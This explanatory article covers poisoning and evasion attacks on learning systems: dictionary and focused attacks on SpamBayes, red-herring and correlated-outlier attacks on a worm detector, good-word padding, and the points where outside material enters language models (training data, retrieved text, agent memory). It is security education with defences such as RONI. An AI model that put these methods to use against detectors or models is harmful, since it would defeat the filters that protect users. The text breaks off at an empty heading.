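# Causative and exploratory attacks on machine learning, and the line between training time and test time

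## What parts of a learning system can an attacker touch?

Machine learning builds a program from examples instead of hand-written rules, which creates a security problem that ordinary software mostly lacks. An attacker who can tamper with the examples can change what the program does, and even without that access may find inputs that the finished program gets wrong. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) called attacks through the training examples causative and attacks that leave training alone exploratory. Most researchers now call them poisoning and evasion, and usually describe the split as one between training time and test time.

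To judge that split, we need to know what parts a learning system has and which of them an attacker can reach. A spam filter is a good first example because its parts are simple enough to inspect down to the arithmetic.

### From a pile of mail to a verdict

SpamBayes is a free spam filter from the early 2000s that sorts incoming email into spam, ham (mail the user wants) and unsure. It learns from old messages that have already been marked as spam or ham, and has no built-in list of suspicious words. The messages are called the training data, and the marks are called labels.

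Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* describes a basic method for learning to filter spam. Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and about as many good ones. His program split each message into tokens (roughly, words), counted how often each token appeared in each set, and built a table giving, for each token, the probability that an email containing it is spam.

Gary Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, reworked the calculation, and SpamBayes uses his version. Let $r_{spam}$ be the share of the spam messages in the training pile that contain the word $w$, and $r_{ham}$ the share of the ham messages that do. The raw spam score of the word, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, write in an equivalent form with message counts, is

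$$P(w) = \frac{r_{spam}}{r_{spam} + r_{ham}}$$

A word that has appeared only once, in a spam message, gets a raw score of 1, which is far too high for so little evidence. Robinson blends the raw score with a neutral starting guess, which counts for less as the word appears in more messages. With his suggested settings (a guess of 0.5, weighted as one message), the word scores 0.75. Blending hardly changes the scores of common words. For example, if "invoice" appears in 20 of 5,000 spam messages and 180 of 5,000 ham messages, its score is 0.10 with or without blending.

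SpamBayes judges a new message by picking out the words with the most telling scores and combining those scores with a statistical test devised by R. A. Fisher. It runs the test twice, once for an unlikely concentration of words typical of ham and once for words typical of spam, and merges the results into a number between 0 and 1. By default, a message that scores up to 0.15 is ham, one that scores above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is unsure. A message with strong evidence both ways, such as a spam that someone forwards to a friend to discuss, scores near 0.5. A short message whose three telling words all have the same record as "invoice" scores about 0.02 and goes to the inbox.

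The procedure that does the counting and the table that comes out of it need separate names. Researchers call the procedure the learner, written $H$, and its product the model, written $f$. Training on a dataset $X$ then gives $f = H(X)$. The numbers that training sets inside the model are its parameters; in SpamBayes they are the word counts and the scores that follow from them. Other learners don't count words, but many follow the same general plan, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write as

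$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

From all the models it can produce ($\Omega$), the learner picks the one with the smallest total penalty. Each training example $x$ with label $y$ adds a loss $\ell$, which is larger the further the model's answer is from the label. The term $\rho$ penalises complexity, which makes the learner less likely to memorise its data, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The sum matters for security because every training example adds a term to it, including any that an attacker wrote.

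Training a model and using it are different operations, even where one program does both. In Mozilla's mail filter, when a user marks a message as junk, the program updates its token counts. When the same filter classifies a message, it weighs the 150 most significant tokens and leaves every count as it was. Training time is the period in which the parameters get their values. Test time is the period in which the model is in use, and people also call it inference time or deployment time. (The name comes from laboratory practice, where researchers try a finished model on examples they held back.)

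### Tomorrow's mail has to look like yesterday's

A filter that learned from last month's mail is useful only if next month's mail resembles it. Formally, this condition is called stationarity, which means that the training data and the data the model is later used on come from the same probability distribution. The formula above depends heavily on stationarity. A learner can't minimise its errors on mail that hasn't arrived yet, so it minimises its errors on old mail instead, and stationarity makes those errors a good stand-in for errors on new mail.

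Real email changes over time even when nobody is attacking, so the mail a filter classifies can differ from the mail it was trained on. An attacker can create such a difference on purpose by changing either the training data or the test data. This breaks the assumption that both come from the same distribution, which Barreno and colleagues treat as the central problem of secure learning.

One way to attack a spam filter is to change the mail it will receive without touching the filter. A spammer replaces common spam words with rarer synonyms, or disguises them. The filter's table of scores stays the same, but the new spam no longer looks like the spam used to compute those scores.

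The other way is to change the pile. If an outsider sends the invented mailbox 100 junk messages that contain "invoice" and the other two telling words, they go into the spam pile because they really are junk. "Invoice" now appears in 120 of 5,100 spam messages and 180 of 5,000 ham, so its score rises from 0.10 to about 0.40. The scores of the other two words rise too. The short legitimate message that used to score 0.02 now scores 0.33, and SpamBayes files it under unsure. The outsider wrote about 1% of the whole pile, a share that researchers call the contamination rate.

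Operators usually retrain a model to correct for ordinary drift. Nelson and colleagues assume an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, such as every week, on all the mail its users receive. Each run adds more text written by strangers, so the retraining that keeps the filter current also gives outsiders a regular chance to influence it. Barreno and colleagues had noticed the same tension in 2006 in online learners, which train continuously.

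### Which mistakes, and who wants them

By convention, the positive class is whatever a detector looks for, so for a spam filter "positive" means spam. A false positive is a good message that the filter calls spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Robinson thought that a single spam in the inbox does no great harm, while a single lost good email might. SpamBayes's third label, "unsure", makes errors harder to count, because a user whose good mail keeps landing there is nearly as badly off as one whose good mail lands in spam.

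An attacker may want a spam filter to make false negatives or false positives. Someone selling watches through spam wants false negatives, so that the ads get through. A contractor trying to keep a customer from seeing rival bids wants false positives, but only on a handful of messages. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants and can do, and a claim that a system is secure means little without one.

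In the threat model that Nelson and colleagues used for SpamBayes, for example, the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't choose the headers. The attacker's mail can get into the training set, always labeled as spam. They considered several ways for it to get there. If the victim retrains on all mail, it gets in automatically. If the victim sorts the mail by hand, it still gets in, correctly labeled as spam. If the victim retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter also gets wrong, which is harder but may be possible.

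Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, because they prefer to overestimate attackers, as is common in computer security. They are more careful about how much the attacker controls. An attacker who writes the whole training set leaves the learner almost nothing to learn from, so they mostly study how small a share the attacker needs. They also point out that an attacker may control messages without controlling their labels, for example where people label the data carefully by hand. In the SpamBayes setting, the attacker writes the message but someone else labels it, which limits some of the attacker's options.

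### The same parts in a language model

A large language model has these parts too. The model $f$ takes text and gives probabilities for the next token. Its parameters are billions of weights, which nobody can read the way one can read a table of word scores. The learner $H$ is a long series of training runs.

Most companies don't publish that series in full, but the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents one for an open model. The model is first pretrained on a very large corpus, here 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Further training follows, including a stage that teaches the model to handle longer texts. The model is then fine-tuned in the broad sense, meaning trained on smaller, chosen data. It learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers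 and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

In pretraining, the label for each position in a text is the token that comes next, so whoever writes a web page supplies both the example and its label. Pretraining has no human sorter to check the labels, as the spam filter does. People provide that check only in fine-tuning, when they write example answers or choose between two candidates.

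The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, so what goes into commercial models is known in outline. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines this requirement. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, private datasets from third parties, material written by vendors and hired professionals, and the output of other models, including GPT-5.4. Conversations can also be included, depending on users' settings. OpenAI answered "no" for data from interactions with the model itself and "yes" for data from interactions with its products, naming ChatGPT and Codex.

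Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similar. It also lists physical texts, chats from users who agree or who send feedback, and data from employees' use of internal models. Neither company uses web data unfiltered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions removing duplicates and filtering with classifiers, and describes crowd workers who choose between answers. It is hard to judge from these documents how much hostile web content could get past this cleaning. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider has named the specific websites it crawls.

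Using a finished language model is also more open-ended than scoring an email. The text that the model receives is its prompt, and the context window is the most text it can take in at once. The user's question is often a small part of the prompt. The developer usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 about a dispute over export controls that came after the end of the model's training data. The passage instructs Claude to confirm the events and adds that it "knows about them only from this notice". If the notice were deleted, the model would no longer have the information, although its parameters would be unchanged. A prompt can even contain worked examples from which the model picks up a new task, again with no change to the parameters, which researchers call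 in-context learning.

Much of the rest of a prompt may come from people unknown to both the developer and the user. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval store, and pastes what it finds into the prompt. An agent, which uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, adds the results of each step to the prompt, including web pages and emails it has opened. Some agents also save notes at the end of one session and load them in the next. This agent memory outlasts the conversation, as the effects of training do, but it is stored in a file outside the model.

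A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separate channels. A language model may follow instructions that an attacker puts in a message, whereas a spam filter can only misjudge the message.

An outsider can also supply the model. NIST notes that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. A team that downloads a base model and fine-tunes it inherits whatever the earlier trainer put into the parameters.

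The places where outside material enters the two systems are these:

| System | Point of entry | Who can supply the material |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Messages in the training pile | Anyone who can send the users mail |
| Spam filter | Labels on those messages | Whoever sorts the mail or marks it as junk |
| Spam filter | A new message awaiting a verdict | Anyone who can send the users mail |
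| Language model | Pretraining corpus | Authors of web pages, publishers, dataset makers |
| Language model | Fine-tuning data | Vendors, crowd workers, other models, users whose chats the developer keeps |
| Language model | Downloaded base model | Whoever trained or altered it |
| Language model | System prompt and user's message | The application's developer and its users |
| Language model | Retrieved text and results of an agent's steps | Authors of the documents, pages and emails involved |
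| Language model | Agent memory | Users, and authors of anything the agent read before saving a note |

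## What did "causative" and "exploratory" mean when the terms were introduced?

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues distinguished causative from exploratory attacks by whether the attacker influences the training data, which is one of many points where outside material can reach a learning system. A causative attack uses that influence to alter the training process. An exploratory attack doesn't alter training and instead uses other techniques, "such as probing the learner or offline analysis, to discover information".

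In 2006, an exploratory attack was an attempt to find something out. Barreno and colleagues used the running example of an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and flags break-ins. They reserved the word "attack" for attempts on the detector's learner and called a break-in to the computers behind it an "intrusion". Finding out which traffic the detector lets through therefore counted as an attack, even if no intrusion followed. In their table of attack types, the causative attacks aim to permit an intrusion or create errors, while the exploratory attacks aim to find something, such as an intrusion that the detector already permits.

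Probing means sending inputs to a system and watching how it responds. If a detector returns "Request denied" when it rejects an input, an attacker can use these responses to map its decision boundary, the border between the inputs it accepts and those it rejects. The number of probes needed depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a detector blocks file transfers above some size between 1 and 1,000 megabytes. An attacker who knows nothing about the shape of the rule may have to try all 1,000 whole-megabyte sizes. An attacker who knows that the rule is a single cut-off can halve the remaining range with each probe and needs about ten. An attacker with enough information about the training data may be able to work out the boundary offline, without probing.

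The defences that Barreno and colleagues proposed fit this definition. They suggested hiding information to counter every kind of exploratory attack. They suggested countering causative attacks by penalising complex models more heavily, so that the training data, including the attacker's part of it, influences the result less.

The taxonomy has two more axes. The first is the type of security violation. An attack violates integrity if it gets harmful inputs through, and availability if it causes errors that make the system unusable. The second is specificity, which ranges from attacks targeted at particular inputs to indiscriminate ones.

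### From discovering to exploiting

By 2008 the definition of an exploratory attack had changed. Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), and a 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues both define exploratory attacks as ones that "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". The definition of a causative attack stayed much the same.

The 2010 definition covers different cases from the 2006 one. A spammer who guesses which words to swap and reaches the inbox has exploited a misclassification without learning much about the filter. This attack is clearly exploratory by the 2010 definition but fits the 2006 one awkwardly. Barreno points out that a hospital's spam filter, trained on the staff's email, may hold medical information in its internal state. Someone who queries the filter to extract that information discovers a lot without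 needing it to misclassify anything. Only the 2006 definition covers this attack, although the 2010 article does discuss leaked information as a direction for research.

Probing remained one of the techniques in the exploratory class. In the 2010 article, a probing attack queries the classifier and uses the labels it returns. An attacker who knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may find misclassified inputs without any queries.

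*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) went back to defining exploratory attacks by discovery. Joseph, Nelson and Tygar worked on this paper as well as those of 2006 and 2010. In the 2011 definition, the exploratory attacker uses techniques such as probing to discover information about the detector "or its training data". The paper also added privacy as a third kind of security violation, which covers the hospital example.

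Both meanings are still in use. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) uses "exploratory" for attacks that extract information and "exploitative" for attacks that cause disruption. It classes both evasion and poisoning as exploitative, whereas evasion is the standard exploratory attack under the 2010 definition.

Under all three Berkeley definitions, an exploratory attacker has no influence on training, so in practice the class includes every attack that isn't causative. In one of the 2010 examples, an attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that bounced messages, vacation replies and angry complaints bury the victim's real mail. The attacker learns nothing about the filter, and the filter need not misclassify anything, since the replies aren't spam. The attack counts as exploratory only because it doesn't affect training. Barreno and colleagues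 concede that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon, and suspect that attackers who can't influence training have better ways to cause a denial of service.

This is also why Barreno considered causative attacks the more fundamental kind of attack on learning. Many systems do badly on cleverly altered inputs, but only a system that learns from data can be made to learn a wrong model.

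### The two games

The 2010 article also formalizes the distinction as two one-shot games between a defender and an attacker, in which each player moves once.

In the exploratory game, the defender first chooses the learner $H$, for example SpamBayes's method of counting and scoring words. The attacker then chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing test data (the E stands for evaluation), such as "find the words in my advert that the filter scores highest and replace them with synonyms".

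Neither player makes any further choices, and the game plays out as follows. A training set $X$ comes from a distribution $P_T$, which the attacker cannot change. Training produces the model, $f = H(X)$. Now the attacker's procedure runs. It can use $X$ and $f$ to the extent that the attacker knows them, and it may involve probing $f$. Its output is a distribution of test data, $P_E = A_E(X, f)$. A test set $E$ comes from that distribution, and the total cost is

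$$\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

The cost function $C$ assigns a number to each combination of a message $x$, the model's verdict $f(x)$ and the true label $y$. Barreno and colleagues generally assume that a cost to the defender is a similar benefit to the attacker. The other two axes of the taxonomy determine which errors have a high cost. For example, an integrity attack concentrates the cost on false negatives, and a targeted attack concentrates it on a few messages.

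Suppose the test set contains 20 adverts from a spammer, and the only cost is 1 for each advert that reaches the inbox. If the filter catches 19 of the adverts as originally written, the total cost is 1. If it catches only 5 after the spammer's procedure has disguised them, the total cost is 15. The learner, training set and model are identical in both cases, so all the extra cost comes from $E$.

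In the causative game, the attacker chooses $A_E$ and also a procedure $A_T$ that determines the training distribution $P_T$. The other steps are the same: $X$ is drawn from $P_T$, training computes $f = H(X)$, $A_E$ produces the test distribution, and the costs are summed. The attacker's influence over $X$ can range from complete control of some fraction of the examples to a slight bias in how the data is generated.

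The two procedures don't have equal information. $A_T$ runs before there is a training set or a model to react to, while $A_E$ can respond to both. A causative attacker in a one-shot game therefore has to predict what training will do with the planted data. (Barreno and colleagues also describe a repeated version, in which the players can use what happened in earlier rounds.)

Huang and colleagues later merged the two games into one. Their attacker has one procedure for the training data and another for the test data, and an exploratory attack is a game in which the attacker doesn't use the training procedure.

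### Two ways to sell a watch

Barreno and colleagues illustrate a causative integrity attack with a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The filter would probably catch it, so before the campaign starts, the spammer sends the victim harmless messages built from the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?"

A person would read the first text as an advert and the second as advice to a shopper. A filter that processes words one at a time cannot distinguish them. The second text contains "you" twice, but Huang and colleagues note that SpamBayes records only whether a word appears in a message, so the two texts match exactly by that measure.

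Suppose "watch" appears in 90 of 5,000 spam messages and 10 of 5,000 ham messages, so the word-score formula gives it a score of 0.90. If 100 of the harmless messages are added to the ham training messages, the word appears in 110 of 5,100. At the next retraining its score falls to about 0.45, and it no longer counts as evidence of spam. The scores of the other words in the advert fall too, and the spammer can then send the original advert unchanged.

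The attack works only if the filter retrains on the harmless messages before the campaign begins. It is also less effective against words with a long record in spam, such as Barreno and colleagues' example, "Viagra". If such a word appeared in 1,000 of the 5,000 spam messages and 10 of the ham, the same 100 messages would lower its score only from 0.99 to 0.90.

The attack also depends on how users label the messages. Huang and colleagues doubt that attackers can easily trick users into marking spam as good mail. The reordered text partly avoids this problem because it isn't selling anything, so a user might honestly mark it as good mail. But if a user finds it suspicious and marks it as spam, the spam scores of all its words go up, which hurts the spammer.

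The exploratory spammer skips all of this and disguises the advert itself with synonyms or altered headers. This spammer doesn't have to wait for retraining or worry about labels, but a disguised advert may sell fewer watches. The spammer also needs a way to tell whether the disguise worked, and trying many variants may attract attention.

The causative attack changes the filter's scores for every sender, so it also helps other spammers selling watches. Disguising a spam message is exploratory because it leaves those scores unchanged.

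### A question of what the attacker can do

An attack is causative if the attacker can affect the data that the learner trains on, and exploratory if not. This is not quite the same as saying that causative attacks happen during training and exploratory ones happen afterwards. Barreno and colleagues write that the influence axis "describes the capability of the attacker", and Huang and colleagues repeat the sentence in 2011.

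The reordered watch messages show why the wording matters. Each one reaches a filter that is already in use and is classified like any other email, so by timing alone it is a test input. It belongs to a causative attack because it later becomes training data. Conversely, the 2010 article mentions an attacker who eavesdrops on network traffic while the defender is collecting training data. This attacker is active at training time, but if they can only listen, any attack they go on to make is exploratory.

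The time-based reading had some support from the people who introduced the terms. In the introduction to the thesis, Barreno describes exploratory attacks as ones that "take place post-training". This is a reasonable shorthand for the one-shot games, because training happens once and the attacker's test data comes after it. It becomes misleading when a filter retrains on mail it has classified.

Later authors often defined the two classes by when an attack happens instead of by what the attacker can do. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) credits the 2006 taxonomy, then describes causative attacks as affecting the training data and exploratory attacks as affecting the model at test time. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine learning systems, lists the two classes under the heading "By Attack Phase". *Fundamentals for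 Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses "causative" just as the name for training-time attacks.

In the 2010 game, a causative attacker chooses $A_T$ and $A_E$ together, and so controls test data as well as training data. The watch spammer needs both procedures, one to send the harmless messages and the other to send the advert. Sorting attacks by phase is therefore also misleading, because it suggests that a causative attacker stops acting once training ends.

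It follows that a causative attacker is at least as strong as an exploratory one who is otherwise in the same position. Fix the learner $H$, let $V(A_T, A_E)$ be the expected total cost to the defender, and let $A_0$ stand for leaving the training data untouched. Then

$$\max_{A_T, A_E} V(A_T, A_E) \geq \max_{A_E} V(A_0, A_E)$$

The right-hand side is the best the exploratory attacker can do. The causative attacker can always match it by choosing $A_0$, if that is allowed, and may do better. Cleaning the training data therefore addresses only part of the threat, so Barreno and colleagues ask that a learner facing causative attacks withstand contaminated training data and also meet the requirements for exploratory attacks.

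Some later work, such as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), also allows a causative attacker to manipulate both training and test data. In its example, the attacker wants private information about the people whose files are in the training set of a malicious-PDF detector. The attacker first plants malicious PDFs in the training data, with features that identify a particular author, and later submits other PDFs with those features to see whether the detector flags them. The results may reveal some of that private information. An exploratory attacker can submit test files in the same way without planting any first, but the causative version requires access both before and after training.

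According to *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), a causative attack may influence both training and test data, or only the training data. Huang and colleagues treat the attacker in their SpamBayes experiments as able to influence only the training data. An outsider who wants a filter to block legitimate invoices can fill the training spam with the word "invoice" but can't change the invoices themselves, because somebody else writes them.

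## How did the two kinds of attack work on spam filters and intrusion detectors?

A single word in SpamBayes is enough to show both kinds of attack. Suppose "quarterly" appears in 10 of 5,000 ham messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. Its raw spam score $P(w)$ is 0, which SpamBayes blends with a neutral guess $x$ by Robinson's formula:

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ is the weight of the guess. If we assume $s = 0.45$ and $x = 0.5$, the score of "quarterly" is

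$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 0}{0.45 + 10} \approx 0.02$$

Now an outsider sends 100 junk messages that contain the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. "Quarterly" appears in 100 of 5,100 spam messages and still in 10 of 5,000 ham, so its raw score is 0.907. The blended score becomes

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.5 + 110 \times 0.907}{0.45 + 110} \approx 0.91$$

The choice of $s$ hardly matters. With the weight of 1 that Robinson suggested, the score would go from 0.05 to 0.90.

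The score moves so far because the word was rare. It appeared in only 0.2% of ham, so ten attack messages would raise its score to about 0.5, and a hundred would make the word look ten times more typical of spam than of ham. If a legitimate message had five telling words, all with this record, its score would rise from near 0 to 0.996, easily enough to send it to the spam folder. Huang and colleagues point out a trade-off for the attacker, because the scores of rare words move fastest but those words are less likely to appear in the mail that the attacker wants to block.

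### Blocking all mail, or one message

Nelson and colleagues worked out which words an attacker should choose. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never makes a message that contains it look less like spam, so extra words never hurt the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word, which in practice means a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues called this the dictionary attack. In what they called the focused attack, the attacker knows the message to be blocked and needs only the words in it.

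They tested both attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around mail from the energy company Enron. For the dictionary attack, they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages that each contained a whole word list. One list was the dictionary from the spell-checker Aspell, with 98,568 words. Another held the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, which included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email.

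Barreno and colleagues later ran the attacks on smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination, which means about ten attack messages. They also simulated an ideal attack that included every possible token. Legitimate mail fared as follows:

| Attack | Ham filed as ham | Ham filed as unsure | Ham filed as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
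| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

Meanwhile, the share of spam the filter caught rose from 80% before the attacks to at least 98% after each of them. An operator who tracked only missed spam would therefore have seen an improvement.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages, and the attack messages were very long. In the 10,000-message experiment, attack messages making up 2% of the training set contained six to seven times as many tokens as all the original mail. An operator who checked message length would probably notice. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they didn't test this.

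The focused attack needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. They assumed the attacker would guess each word of a target correctly with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The scores of the guessed words rose sharply, while those of the missed words fell only slightly, because the added spam did not contain them.

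In the later runs, with 1% contamination, an attacker who guessed half the words got 23% of the target messages labeled spam and another 71% labeled unsure. An attacker who knew every word got 86% labeled spam. Nelson and colleagues had reported a weaker attack with half the words, which misclassified 32% of targets at 2% contamination, but that figure may include only the messages labeled spam.

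Both attacks require the victim to train the filter on the attacker's mail. The attacker doesn't have to see or query the filter. The focused attack also requires the attacker to know something about a message that hasn't arrived yet.

This difference in scope matters for defence. Nelson and colleagues proposed a check called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which trains small filters with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes the results much worse on a set of test emails. In the later experiments, RONI removed every dictionary attack message, and the filter again classified 95% of ham correctly. It caught only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target, and 25% when the attacker knew all of it. RONI can miss these messages because a focused attack affects one future email, which may look nothing like the test emails. RONI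 also made training about a hundred times slower, although Barreno and colleagues hadn't optimised it. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested adopting the check anyway. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that people training the filter by hand already did something like it by intuition.

### Misleading a worm detector with real worms

Intrusion detectors had the same weakness. A worm is a program that spreads by breaking into one computer after another. A detector can block it by looking for a signature, a pattern of bytes typical of the worm. A polymorphic worm rewrites most of its bytes each time it spreads. Polygraph, a research system, looked for the few byte strings that such a worm can't change because the break-in depends on them. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how a worm's author could mislead Polygraph.

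One of Polygraph's learners collects samples of a worm, builds a signature from every string that all the samples share, and blocks only traffic that contains all those strings. In what Newsome and colleagues called a red herring attack, the worm's author adds strings that the worm doesn't need. If every early copy carries 400 of them, the signature will require all 400, and the author can get past it by leaving one out. Once Polygraph has collected a copy without that string and published a new signature, the author leaves out another, and so on up to 400 times.

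This version requires the author to notice when a new signature comes out. A simpler version avoids that by including each of the $\alpha$ unneeded strings in each copy with probability $p$. After $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^s$ of the strings will have appeared in every sample by chance, and the signature will demand them all. A new copy carries all of them with probability $p^{\alpha p^s}$, so the share of worms that get through is

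$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\alpha p^s}$$

With 400 strings, $p = 0.995$ and 100 samples, the signature contains about 242 unneeded strings and misses 70% of worms. Hamsa, a rival detector that stops adding strings once a signature is specific enough, misses 5% under the same conditions.

Newsome and colleagues simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, assuming, in the defender's favor, that every new signature reached all of them instantly. Without the attack, Polygraph needed five samples, and the worm infected 4,990 computers, or 0.5%. When the attacker dropped strings one at a time, the worm infected 330,000 computers, and with the random version of the attack it infected 305,000.

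Red herrings don't work on Polygraph's other learner, a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each string as if the strings were independent. Newsome and colleagues found a different attack for it, the correlated outlier attack. The worm's author picks strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic and puts a random few of them in each copy of the worm.

For example, suppose ten such strings all occur in the same 5% of legitimate requests, and each worm carries three of the ten. Each string then appears in 30% of worms and 5% of legitimate requests, so the learner multiplies a request's worm score by 6 for each string it contains. A legitimate request with all ten scores $6^{10}$, about 60 million. If the strings that the worm needs occur in one legitimate request in 10,000, the worm scores $6^3 \times 10{,}000$, about 2 million. The legitimate request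 scores higher than the worm because the learner treats the ten strings as separate clues, even though they always occur together in legitimate requests. Any threshold that stops the worm also blocks 5% of legitimate traffic, and collecting more samples doesn't help.

Every sample in these attacks was a real worm with the correct label. Earlier work had fooled Polygraph by slipping harmless traffic into its collection of worms. An operator can prevent that by running each sample on a monitored computer to see whether it breaks in, but this check doesn't exclude a real worm with misleading extra strings. Newsome and colleagues suggested that a detector should identify which parts of a sample cause the break-in and ignore the rest.

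These attacks depend on the attacker getting samples into the training data, which is easy for a worm that spreads widely. The correlated outlier attack also requires the attacker to guess about legitimate traffic they can't see. A patient attacker could reduce the guesswork by sending harmless traffic with invented strings months before the attack, before having a way to break in.

### Using the words the filter already trusts

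According to Huang and colleagues, real spammers mostly used exploratory attacks. Many disguised suspicious words, and others padded their spam with innocent ones.

In the SpamBayes example, the second method uses "quarterly" at its original score of 0.02. A short advert containing five words typical of spam, each scoring 0.95, gets a score of 0.9996 and is clearly spam. Adding five words with the same counts as "quarterly" lowers the advert's score to 0.47, which is unsure. Adding fifteen lowers it to 0.07, and the advert goes to the inbox. The attack changes none of the filter's counts. This spammer needs good words to keep their low scores, whereas the dictionary attack raises those scores so that other people's mail is lost.

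Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried this attack on SpamBayes in 2004. They trained the filter on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, took one short spam that it caught easily, and made 1,000 versions by adding random words from a list of common English words. With 50 added words, SpamBayes classified 984 versions as unsure. With 100, it let 943 into the inbox, and with 200, it let them all in. Training the filter on the original spam beforehand helped only a little, and 735 of the versions with 100 added words still reached the inbox.

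Another filter in the same test, CRM114, caught every version. Wittel and Wu started from only one spam message and said that larger tests were needed.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, ran a larger one in 2005. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate spam from ham as well as possible. They then measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, depending on how the spammer found the words:

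| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| Querying until enough good words turn up | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Querying for the best words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The guesser looks for words that are common in public collections of ordinary text and rare in an archive of spam. This is less reliable than it looks in the table. Words from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, but it took 735 of them to beat the maximum entropy filter. A spammer who can't test the result doesn't know which collection to use.

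Words picked at random from a dictionary made spam look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. But they worked on SpamBayes in Wittel and Wu's test, though the spammer needed about four times as many of them as of common words. Whether a word helps the spammer depends on the mail the filter has seen.

A spammer who queries the filter needs an account behind it to see which messages arrive. Lowd and Meek start with a legitimate message and change it word by word into a spam until the verdict flips, which leaves a message that the filter only just classifies as spam. If adding a word to this message flips the verdict back, the word is good. They consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

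These filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate, although users' labelling mistakes accounted for some of it. Lowd and Meek briefly tried a 5% limit and found the filters easier to fool.

The only remedy they found was frequent retraining. When spam was padded with words from the quicker of the two query methods, naive Bayes blocked 63% less of it and maximum entropy blocked nearly 100% less. After retraining on the padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But retraining on padded spam raises the spam scores of innocent words, which is how the dictionary attack works. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two earlier tests of this effect, in which common words lowered a filter's precision (the share of messages it marked as spam that were spam) from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

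Attackers can get past an intrusion detector in the same way, by blending in with normal behaviour. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Tan and colleagues on stide, a detector that checks short sequences of the requests programs make to the operating system and flags any sequence absent from its record of normal use. Tan and colleagues rewrote known break-ins so that the shortest unfamiliar sequence was longer than the sequences stide checked, so every sequence it checked matched one from normal use.

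### How many queries does an attacker need?

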